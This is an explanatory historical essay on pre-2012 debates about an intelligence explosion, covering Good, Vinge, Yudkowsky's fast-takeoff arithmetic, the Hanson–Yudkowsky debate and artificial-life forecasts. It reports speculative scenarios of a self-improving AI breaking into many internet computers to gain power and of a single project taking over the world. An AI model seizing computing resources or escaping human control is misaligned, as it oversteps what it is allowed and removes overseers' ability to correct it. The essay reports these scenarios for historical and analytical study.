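# How complexity scientists reasoned about an intelligence explosion before deep learning

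## The communities, the terms and Good's argument

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines that can design better machines keep doing so until they far exceed human intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, gave the idea its best-known statement in 1965. From the 1980s on, two groups argued about it. The first was made up of transhumanists and, later, writers on rationality and AI, many of whom expected a runaway within their own lifetimes. The second was complexity scientists, who study systems of many interacting parts, such as economies, ecosystems and immune systems, and who often worked at or near the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. They were already familiar with processes that speed themselves up, because evolution and technology both build on their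 own earlier products. But they disagreed about whether machine intelligence or technology would run away.

### Good's argument

Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is about how the brain recalls things and how it might store meaning. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start. It can be set out in the following steps.

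1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, so the step would repeat.
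5. Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good did not write out step 4, but an explosion, as opposed to a few rounds of improvement, requires it, because each round has to produce enough improvement to drive the next. Step 3 also implicitly assumes that the design of the first ultraintelligent machine leaves room for improvement. If it does, a better designer than the people who designed that machine ought to be able to improve on their work.

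Good argued that if anyone built an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He was less confident that anyone would build one within the twentieth century, which he called "more probable than not".

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but replied that if engineers could build one, it was "fairly probable" that at double the cost it would be ultraintelligent. He made this step in a single sentence and gave no calculation for the factor of two. He also estimated, half in fun, what the machine might be worth. An economist had valued J. M. Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good put the machine at a million times that, while warning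 that its value might be negative because the human race might become redundant.

Later writers often left out two important details of Good's argument. First, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural net, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. Its builders would need some theory of how brains work, but they would not have to solve every problem of meaning beforehand, because the net might learn meaning for itself. Second, he said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

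Turing had a similar idea before Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline on the website LessWrong, lists a 1951 text in which Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". It also lists a 1959 report in which Good had already described the explosion without yet calling it that.

### Vinge's dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, brought the idea to a much larger audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he quoted Good's paragraph and wrote that he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

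Vinge argued for acceleration by analogy. Animals solve new problems hardly faster than natural selection does, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate a "what if" in their heads. He thought minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and would create even more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale.

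Where Good had one machine in view, Vinge named four routes:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend largely on faster hardware, and Vinge drew the date mostly from the steady improvement of hardware up to then.

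Vinge also described what would happen if the event were not coming. At a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, most participants estimated that machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people had assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Vinge reasoned that if the minority were right, machines would become very powerful but there would be no runaway. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to continue it.

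Vinge called the event "the Singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange between the founder of the Extropian movement and the inventor and futurist, distinguishes three senses of the word. The first is a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully predict. In the second, superintelligent AI follows at once upon human-level AI and leaves people behind. The third is a "surge", a historically brief transition to a posthuman condition in which the rate of change never comes near infinity. Only the second sense is close to what Good described, and a writer can reject it while accepting either of the others. More did roughly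 that, since he thought a surge likely and an instantaneous break unlikely.

### What the Santa Fe Institute studied

The institute grew out of two workshops in 1984. Wolfram recalls in *My Part in an Origin Story* that a couple of dozen men, mostly in their sixties, attended the first, on 5 and 6 October. The founders, including the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, wanted a place for questions that fell between the established sciences.

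A guess that very different systems obey common rules held the programme together. In a working paper, the computer scientist John Holland (1993) named economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks, and explained that researchers at the institute grouped them because of an "intuition" that general principles govern them all. Elsewhere he counted artificial intelligence among the fields that encounter such systems. In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland wrote that these systems stay far from equilibrium throughout their history and keep going only by adapting to surroundings that keep producing something new. Mathematics that looks for fixed points is therefore of little help in studying them.

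Three terms from this programme come up again and again.

A *complex adaptive system* consists of many interacting agents that change their behaviour with experience. In a second working paper, Holland (1993) describes large numbers of diverse agents "that learn as they interact". The learning can also take place over generations. The Santa Fe Institute's online glossary gives the example of the rough-skinned newt, which evolved increasingly strong poison against predators while the common garter snake evolved resistance to it. A dose that protected a newt's ancestors may no longer protect the newt. Each population keeps changing the problem the other has to solve.

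*Emergence* is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts specifies and that is hard to predict from them. A standard example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other squares stay the same. A certain arrangement of five live squares, called a "glider", moves diagonally across the grid by one square every four steps, even though the rules contain nothing about movement or gliders.

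*Self-organisation* is the rise of order across a whole system from local interactions alone, without a plan or a controller. Ants are the usual example. Langton (1996), in *A Dynamical Pattern*, points out that no ant in a colony gives the others orders. Each ant has a small set of behaviours for responding to the ants it meets and the ground around it, and the colony as a whole acts in a way that is "close to being intelligent". Self-organisation overlaps with emergence, but it concerns how order arises, while emergence concerns what kind of property appears.

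These definitions are less precise than they look. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine Ubiquity that a complex system could not yet be formally defined, because words such as "adaptive", "intelligent" and "emergent" had no precise meanings. Anyone who bases an argument on emergence therefore has to define the word for the case at hand.

Artificial life, the branch of this work that tries to make lifelike, evolving systems in software, hardware or chemistry, bears directly on runaway machines. Its organiser, the computer scientist Christopher Langton, wanted to build life and eventually intelligence from the bottom up, out of many simple parts, whereas traditional AI had tried to write down the rules of intelligence from the top down. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, writing from within the field, forecast artificial organisms that would evolve extremely fast.

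### The Extropians and the early rationalists

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that formed around the philosopher Max More. Their journal, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988, followed by a busy email list and an institute that closed in 2006. In the 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More's outlook combined perpetual progress, "practical optimism" and self-transformation through science. It also drew heavily on evolutionary theory, which More had taught to college students and which suggested that humanity need not be the high point of evolution. More named the biologist Richard Dawkins, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Vinge among the people who had shaped this thinking.

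The early rationalists emerged about a decade later, partly from the same email list. Their central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to work on what would happen if a machine improved itself. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006, and Yudkowsky launched the community site LessWrong in 2009. The group was most active between 2000 and 2012, and it cared more than the Extropians had about the step-by-step logic of Good's argument and his proviso on control.

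### Where the groups met

The communities overlapped early. In September 1987 Langton brought about 160 people to Los Alamos National Laboratory for the first workshop on artificial life, which the Santa Fe Institute helped sponsor. The proceedings came out in the institute's book series in 1989. Their table of contents, listed on the page *ALIFE 1987* in the computer-science bibliography dblp, includes two authors whom the Extropians read closely, Moravec and Eric Drexler. Moravec contributed "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway", which comes directly before a chapter by Dawkins on the evolution of evolvability. Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made the case for molecular machines, contributed a paper comparing how far biological and nanomechanical systems can evolve.

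The field grew quickly. Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, counted about 340 scientists at the second meeting, held in Santa Fe in February 1990.

Ideas passed in both directions. When a reporter asked Langton about the prospect of children growing up among artificial life, he asked which children the reporter meant, the biological ones or "the artifactual children of my mind", and credited the phrase to Moravec. Vinge, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, cites work on artificial life and emergent computation in his essay. He also includes a reason for doubting the Singularity, the suspicion that neurons compute far more than expected. One of his two sources for it is a study led by Steen Rasmussen, an artificial life researcher at Los Alamos who also had papers in the 1987 proceedings.

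The Extropians also admired what they called "spontaneous order", and by the early 1990s it was one of their published principles. They took the idea chiefly from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets and customs show an order that nobody designed. Stuart Kauffman, a biologist at the Santa Fe Institute, used the same words for a claim about chemistry. According to Yaeger's report of the 1990 talk, Kauffman argued that any sufficiently rich mixture of catalytic polymers will contain a set whose members help to produce one another, so we should expect life to arise from such a mixture. In both uses, order can arise without a designer. The Extropians also treated spontaneous order as a precept about how people should live, which Kauffman's claim about chemistry could neither support nor refute.

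Later meetings were more openly about the Singularity. Hanson arranged a written debate on Vinge's idea in 1998, and the invitees listed in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) included Good, More, Yudkowsky and the complexity researchers Francis Heylighen and Cosma Shalizi. In 2000 Holland appeared with Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford symposium. The Singularity Institute's public conferences, the Singularity Summits, ran from 2006 to 2012 and brought in outside speakers, including Mitchell in 2012. The groups knew of each other and sometimes read each other's work, but they had no joint research programme and mostly published in different places for different readers.

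### The people, and why the story stops around 2012

The Santa Fe researchers discussed here all held posts at the Santa Fe Institute. Langton ran its artificial life programme, Holland worked there while holding a chair at the University of Michigan, Kauffman did much of his work on self-organisation there, and Mitchell became an external professor. The institute's researchers were never clearly separate from those at Los Alamos, a short drive away. Langton had posts at both, and Farmer moved from the laboratory to the institute.

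By the mid-1990s there were also complexity research centres at Los Alamos and the University of Illinois, both listed on the Exploratorium's *Santa Fe Institute* page. Heylighen worked in Brussels and helped edit the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems thinking that followed the Santa Fe work closely. Stephen Wolfram attended the founding workshop in 1984 but later built his own research programme and software company.

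Some writers were close to these scientists without being complexity scientists. The most important is Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, whose 1994 book *Out of Control* introduced Langton and the artificial life researchers to a general readership. Kelly drew on what he learned from them to argue against a sudden takeoff, but he argued as a journalist, without models or data of his own.

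The cut-off at about 2012 marks a change in the evidence. That autumn a deep neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years deep learning had taken over most of AI research. From then on, anyone arguing about an intelligence explosion could point to systems whose abilities rose as their makers added data and computing power. Before that, both sides had to reason from evolution, economic history and the price of computer chips. The rationalists' Singularity Institute held its last Summit in October 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a few months later.

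## The Extropian and early rationalist case for a fast takeoff

Good left open how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it, and how long each round of design would take. The Extropians and the early rationalists tried to answer both questions. Yudkowsky, who belonged to both groups, went furthest. His full case for a fast takeoff has six steps.

1. Computers become fast enough to run a mind.
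2. Someone writes a program that is worse than people at most things but good at designing AI programs.
3. The program improves itself, including the abilities it uses to make improvements.
4. Each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more of about the same size, so the process does not die out.
5. Because the program runs at electronic speed, the rounds take days or hours instead of years.
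6. The project that wrote the program keeps the gains to itself and overtakes the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky put this together over about twelve years, and he began with speed.

### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' list, when he was seventeen. The essay's best-known passage starts from the observation that computer speed doubles about every two years. The people who bring about each doubling think at a constant speed, so they do two years of work in two calendar years. Yudkowsky then supposed that equally capable AIs take over the job. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but the AIs run on the computers they are improving, so after the first doubling they do two years of work in one calendar year.

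A 2005 blog post, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, quotes the intervals as two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and gives 2021 as the date when computers would match the brain. The version of the essay that Robin Hanson quoted in 1998 put that date at about 2035. The estimate could change this much because it depended on the brain's raw processing power, which nobody knew well.

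The intervals form a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The 1998 version says that computing power becomes infinite six months after the third doubling. The arithmetic is correct, because the first three doublings take three and a half years and all the later ones together take six months more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published the same model in 1985.

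The sum holds only if later doublings take no more work than the first. Suppose instead that each doubling takes *w* times as much work as the one before. After *n* doublings the designers think 2ⁿ times as fast but have *w*ⁿ times as much to do, so the next doubling takes 2 × (*w*/2)ⁿ years. If *w* is less than 2, the intervals add up to 4/(2 − *w*) years. If *w* is 2 or more, the total is infinite.

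| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings take | All doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the same | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 times as much | 16.1 years | 40 years |
| twice as much | 20 years | forever |
| 2.5 times as much | 66.5 years | forever |

If the work doubles each time, the extra work cancels out the designers' extra speed, and computers double in speed every two years indefinitely, just as they did when people designed them. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down even though the designers keep thinking faster. The essay gave no estimate of *w*.

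The series also assumes that all the work happens inside the computers. Suppose each doubling also requires three months of work outside them, such as building a factory for the new chips. Ten doublings then take six and a half years, and no doubling can take less than three months. The takeoff no longer reaches infinity, but it is still fast, because growth approaches four doublings a year, which is a sixteenfold annual increase.

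*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves a general result for progress that comes in separate rounds. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. Shorter and shorter rounds do not guarantee a finite total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up without limit, while rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on add up to about 1.64 years. Hans Moravec had found the same boundary earlier. He showed that the total time is finite if the designers' speed grows with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows in proportion to that number. The 2026 paper describes it as highly unlikely that anyone could make the rounds arbitrarily short.

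### The Extropians disagree

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single version of it properly, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's. He allowed each of them up to 1,500 words (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*), and 13 replied. Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Heylighen, Shalizi and Kevin Kelly were invited but did not send comments. The discussion could have been a direct exchange between the Extropians and people who studied complex systems, but it became mostly an argument among transhumanists and science-fiction writers.

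They also disagreed with each other. Yudkowsky took the most extreme position, writing that the last stage could take a fraction of a second and could start from a program far less intelligent than a person. He owned T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", though he described the date as a target, not a prediction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the word stood for at least three separate claims:

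- *Verticality*: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: someone creates an intelligence far beyond the human level.
- *Unpredictability*: nobody can foresee what happens afterwards.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but saw that a person could accept one and reject another. He accepted the claim about superintelligence, and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) he argued for expecting it within the first third of the twenty-first century. He doubted the claim about unpredictability. He argued that the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that someone who knew those values could predict a good deal about what it would do. He also pointed out that if nobody could foresee anything, there would be no reason to try to make the outcome good.

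Max More disputed the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinge had told him that most people balked at human-level AI but easily accepted that superintelligence would follow. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that faster hardware would soon speed it up, but he saw no reason why fast human-level thinkers should quickly find out how to make better ones. Vinge himself had noted that a very fast dog still cannot play chess. People already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. An AI might think faster than one person, but a community of researchers can divide up the work. More also expected experiments and slower collaborators to hold a fast mind back. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

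The comparison with cognitive scientists is the weakest part of More's argument. An AI might be able to read its own code, change it and test the changes on a copy, none of which scientists can do with their own brains. But More was right that Vinge had not explained how the first human-level machine would find ways to improve itself.

Hanson, writing as a participant, argued that design tasks get harder as the easy gains run out. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September (Hanson 1998), he accepted that future minds might be radically different from ours and turned to timing. Vinge had suggested that faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list,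 replied that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking for their speed to matter, but would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, at current rates, total computing power would double perhaps every two years, which was hardly the sudden runaway that Vinge described. Finney's reply was fair within its limits, because the four-year series begins only when machines do the designing and so could not be tested against growth figures from before 1998.

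On 18 September Hanson questioned the series itself. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in hardware doubling times, and he doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback. He wrote that it was not plausible as a forecast, because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human engineers. He still called the scenario pessimistic, because it assumed improvements only in the speed of thought and not in its quality.

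He thought that with the computing power of a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with transhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody funded such a project, so the claim went untested.

Vinge, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, was milder in his replies than in his 1993 essay. He reduced his position to the claims that continued technical progress would plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before it. He did not think anything would become infinite, and he called Verticality a plausible side effect. Asked for odds, he ranked a "very hard takeoff" through finely distributed computer systems as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity second, because programmers might never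 learn to manage complexity. He put slower routes, in which people and computers gradually merge, below both.

He also described what failure might look like. In what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so each doubling of hardware adds the same amount. Vinge offered this only as a scenario, but a later dissenter on LessWrong claimed something very close to it. The post *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* ("foom" was the site's slang for a sudden takeoff) compares two memory upgrades about twenty years apart. The second was four thousand times larger than the first, but each doubled the computer's memory, and they seemed to help about equally. The post also points out that each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a chess program's Elo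 rating. But an Elo rating is itself a logarithm of playing strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, so the same results could equally show strength growing exponentially.

Vinge thought people could watch for signs of whether the Singularity was coming. If programmers kept engineering software in a fully deterministic way, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later were best described in biological terms, the Singularity was probably coming. Fourteen years after he wrote this, neural networks began to dominate AI research. He chose a good sign, although it is evidence about whether superhuman AI is possible, not about how quickly it would arrive.

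Hanson was disappointed to conclude that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes once superhumans exist, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had complained that few of the people who expected fast change agreed on what it was or why it would come. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he did not see the problem. He argued that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, so they should discuss what would happen on Earth rather than what Vinge had in mind. But he admitted that if the Singularity came through changes to human brains, everything he had said about AI would be irrelevant.

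### Seed AI and recursion

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote around 2000, describes what he called a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and then redesign the result. A seed AI needs only to be good enough at AI design, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people in every intellectual activity. The explosion would therefore start earlier, perhaps while the program still seems unimpressive at everything else, and people would have less warning. The plan also describes a race between AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity.

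The closest thing to a seed AI at the time was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could modify those rules. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran the program. EURISKO produced some striking results, including winning designs for a fleet-building war game, but its progress stalled because its improved rules did not lead to enough further improvements. Self-modification is therefore not sufficient for an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky later argued using EURISKO as an example.

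By 2007 Yudkowsky had separated his argument from trends in hardware. He distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity and placed himself in Good's, which was about machines improving machines. Kurzweil's school projected exponential trends such as Moore's law, and Vinge's was about the limits of prediction. Yudkowsky set out the details of his argument in a run of posts in late 2008. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists their titles, which include "Cascades, Cycles, Insight...", "...Recursion, Magic" and "Hard Takeoff".

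Yudkowsky used *insight* to mean knowledge that shortens a search. An engineer who understands why a design works can go straight to a good one without trying thousands of variants, so progress can come in jumps. He used *recursion* to mean feeding the results of a process back into the process. Natural selection produced brains, which did not then change how selection works. People have improved their tools, knowledge and research methods, but with much the same brain. He thought earlier progress had been fairly steady because the brain stayed fixed, whereas an AI that rewrote its own thinking would change that part of the loop too.

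*Sustained Strong Recursion* distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In it, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to use the computers of 1998, or could use those of 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change little, from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. The engineers did their thinking with their brains, so computing power was not what limited them. The 1996 series applies only when the designers themselves run on the chips.

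Yudkowsky relied on an analogy with nuclear physics to argue from recursive self-improvement to an explosion. *Why AI may not foom*, a sceptical LessWrong post, notes that he often returned to it. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits each one causes. If *k* is 0.9, a single split leads to about ten in all and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the hundredth generation is about 12,500 times as large as the first. For an AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

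Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either fizzle out or explode. Long, steady improvement would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that. He added that an AI might not have to wait for better chips, since it could take over more existing computers. Even *Why AI may not foom* acknowledges the risk that the first successful general AI would break into many machines on the internet and use the extra power to improve itself.

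In this analogy, growth continues if *k* is above 1, but its speed also depends on how far above 1 *k* is and how long each generation takes. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran with *k* at about 1.0006, so its reaction took roughly 1,150 generations, or about two minutes, to double. A research programme with the same *k* and one round of improvement a month would need 96 years to double. An AI could therefore pass the threshold and still have a slow takeoff. *k* will also fall over time if AI designers find the easy improvements first.

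Yudkowsky later made this the centre of the argument. The main issue in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", presented in the LessWrong post *New report*, is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more an AI improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He looked for evidence in brain size, speed of thought and the way groups of people solve problems. One example, which bears on More's point about dividing up the work, is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd on the internet that chose its moves by vote. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that many minds do not add up to one much better mind. But it was only one game, and research teams do not usually choose their next step by public vote.

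### One project against the world

Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to happen in one place, though everything described so far could also happen to the whole world at once. The Extropians had already argued about this. In his 1998 comment, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg reasoned that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so a group must be large to get far ahead in every field. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. The United States had built the first nuclear weapons but could not stop others from following. Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably also arrive after plenty of earlier research, with competing groups and early prototypes, so its first owner would be unlikely to dominate everyone else.

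Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the question on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book in 2013. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that is looking for investors. It plans to develop a set of tools in secret, using each to improve the others, and then to enter most industries and "take over the world" once its costs are low enough. In the opening posts, the two considered what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something "the same order of Cool" as the invention of animal brains.

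Hanson did not expect any single project to meet that standard. Farming and industry had both raised the rate of economic growth enormously, but the gains spread through trade and copying, and no single village or factory took over the world. He thought AI would also advance through many modest contributions. He expected teams to buy and borrow improvements from one another, and a leader that refused to trade to fall behind the teams that traded.

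Yudkowsky thought AI might break this pattern. A few deep insights could matter more than a large stock of knowledge, and a single team might find them first. A program that had rewritten itself might also make discoveries that worked only within its own design, so rivals could not buy or copy them. The two men disagreed mainly about how far intelligence depends on a few general principles and how easily an improvement passes from one system to another.

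The value of a lead also depends on the speed of the takeoff. If two projects are six months apart and computers double in speed every two years, the leader's machines are always about 19% faster. In the four-year series, the gap grows. After three years and nine months, the leader has completed four doublings and its rival two, so the leader's machines are four times as fast. Six weeks later they are eight times as fast, and the ratio keeps rising without limit. If each doubling takes at least three months, the ratio eventually settles at about four.

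As of December 2026, no project has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, which are close in ability, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. All three leaders are large companies with enormous computing budgets, not small projects. Much of their progress has come from training on more data with more computing power, which a well-funded rival can also buy, and rivals have picked up new methods quickly. Sandberg and Hanson described this situation much better than Yudkowsky did. However, the three companies have stronger models that they have not released, so one of them could have a larger lead than the public models show.

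Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. AI now speeds up some AI research, but people still direct that research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. A lead of a few months has not been decisive so far because each new generation of models has taken months to build, but it would matter much more if a generation took a week.

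## Artificial life researchers who expected runaway evolution

Yudkowsky's argument depends on each improvement leading to at least one more. John von Neumann had looked for a similar condition about half a century earlier, in machines that build other machines. Around 1990 some artificial life researchers went further and predicted an explosion from evolution, with artificial organisms changing far faster than animals and plants do. Unlike Good and the Extropians, they could test part of the idea by running evolution inside a computer and seeing whether it kept going.

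### Von Neumann's threshold

In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann pointed out an apparent contradiction between two obvious facts. Organisms produce others like themselves, and over long ages their descendants have become more elaborate. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, because it must contain a full description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. If organisms worked the same way, each generation would be simpler than the last.

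He used "complication" to mean how difficult an object's tasks are, rather than how intricate the object is. He answered the puzzle by proposing that complication has a critical size, below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, they can build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, assuming a dozen or two kinds of simple part such as girders, switches and artificial muscles.

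To show that a machine need not build something simpler than itself, he designed one with four components:

- A, a constructor that builds any machine from a coded description
- B, a copier that duplicates descriptions
- C, a controller that switches the other two on and off
- a description of A, B and C together

C first has B make two copies of the description. A then builds a new A, B and C from one copy, using it up. Finally, C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and separates that machine from the original. Because A follows the description as a set of instructions, while B copies it without following it, the description does not have to contain a description of itself.

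The design also allows for inheritance. The machine and its description can include a further device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. A random change in the description of D will appear in every later generation, whereas a change in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. Most mutations are therefore harmful, as in living things, but some are inherited.

This establishes that self-reproduction is possible, which is far from showing that an explosion would follow. Von Neumann had no way to measure complication, and he could only partly answer whether such machines would evolve towards greater efficiency, because he could not say exactly what efficiency meant. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) adds that he described a system that could become more complex but did not ask what would drive it to do so. There is no obvious reason why a machine that already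 copies itself well would become cleverer.

### Farmer and Belin's forecast

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin gave a reason to expect rapid change. In *Artificial Life*, a paper for Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday, Farmer and Belin (1990) predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. These organisms would be alive under any reasonable definition. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. One of their examples was a NASA study of mining machines that would copy themselves on the Moon, starting from only 100 tonnes of equipment.

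Farmer and Belin base their argument for speed on how organisms pass on what they gain. In Darwinian evolution, changes arise at random and offspring inherit only genes, so what an animal learns is lost when it dies. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that offspring also inherit acquired traits, such as a neck that a giraffe has lengthened by stretching. Giraffes do not inherit longer necks this way, but human culture does work like this, because people can teach their children what they have learned. Farmer and Belin estimate that humans took perhaps fifty thousand years to get from the emergence of language to landing on the Moon, which is very fast by biological standards.

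Culture had left the human brain largely unchanged, and they thought the brain's limited capacity held cultural change back. Artificial organisms would remove this limit because their genomes would be readable and easy to edit. An artificial giraffe, for example, would realise that longer necks would be useful and engineer them into its offspring. People would do the editing at first, for commercial purposes, but the organisms would increasingly edit themselves as they became more intelligent. Eighteen years later, Yudkowsky made much the same contrast between a fixed brain and a self-modifying AI.

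In Good's argument, the things being designed also take over the designing, but his explosion begins with a single machine that surpasses people at everything. Farmer and Belin's organisms could start out quite stupid and gradually become part of daily life. Farmer and Belin also compared the coming acceleration with the one that culture had brought, which suggests a large jump to a faster rate of change. They did not argue that the rate would then keep rising, though their account does not rule this out.

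Farmer and Belin worried more than Good about what might go wrong. They wrote that artificial life could be "the ugliest terrestrial disaster", and they feared self-reproducing weapons most. Nuclear arsenals had already proved hard to dismantle, and weapons that reproduced might be impossible to dismantle even if every government agreed to try. They therefore hoped for treaties before anyone built such weapons. They did not think it would be a disaster in itself if other organisms replaced humanity, since no species lasts forever and its successors might be wiser. They cared about the form and drives that people gave the first organisms, because people would have less influence later.

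### Checking the hardware estimate

Farmer and Belin estimated that a brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each handling about 100 bits per second, for a total of 10¹² bits per second. They thought computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling every two years, and concluded that computers would match the brain by about 2025. Elsewhere in the paper they gave 2030.

The date does not follow from the figures. At their growth rate, computers would become about 180,000 times as powerful between 1990 and 2025. If computers reached 10¹² bits per second, the estimate for the brain, only in 2025, they would have been handling fewer than six million in 1990, when an ordinary personal computer was already much faster. In June 1993 the world's fastest computer, a CM-5 at Farmer's old laboratory in Los Alamos, performed about 60 billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or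 nearly 4 × 10¹² bits per second. It had therefore passed the estimate for the brain 32 years before 2025. The date probably owes more to Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* they cite for the growth curve. Moravec assumed a more powerful brain and expected personal computers to match it by 2030.

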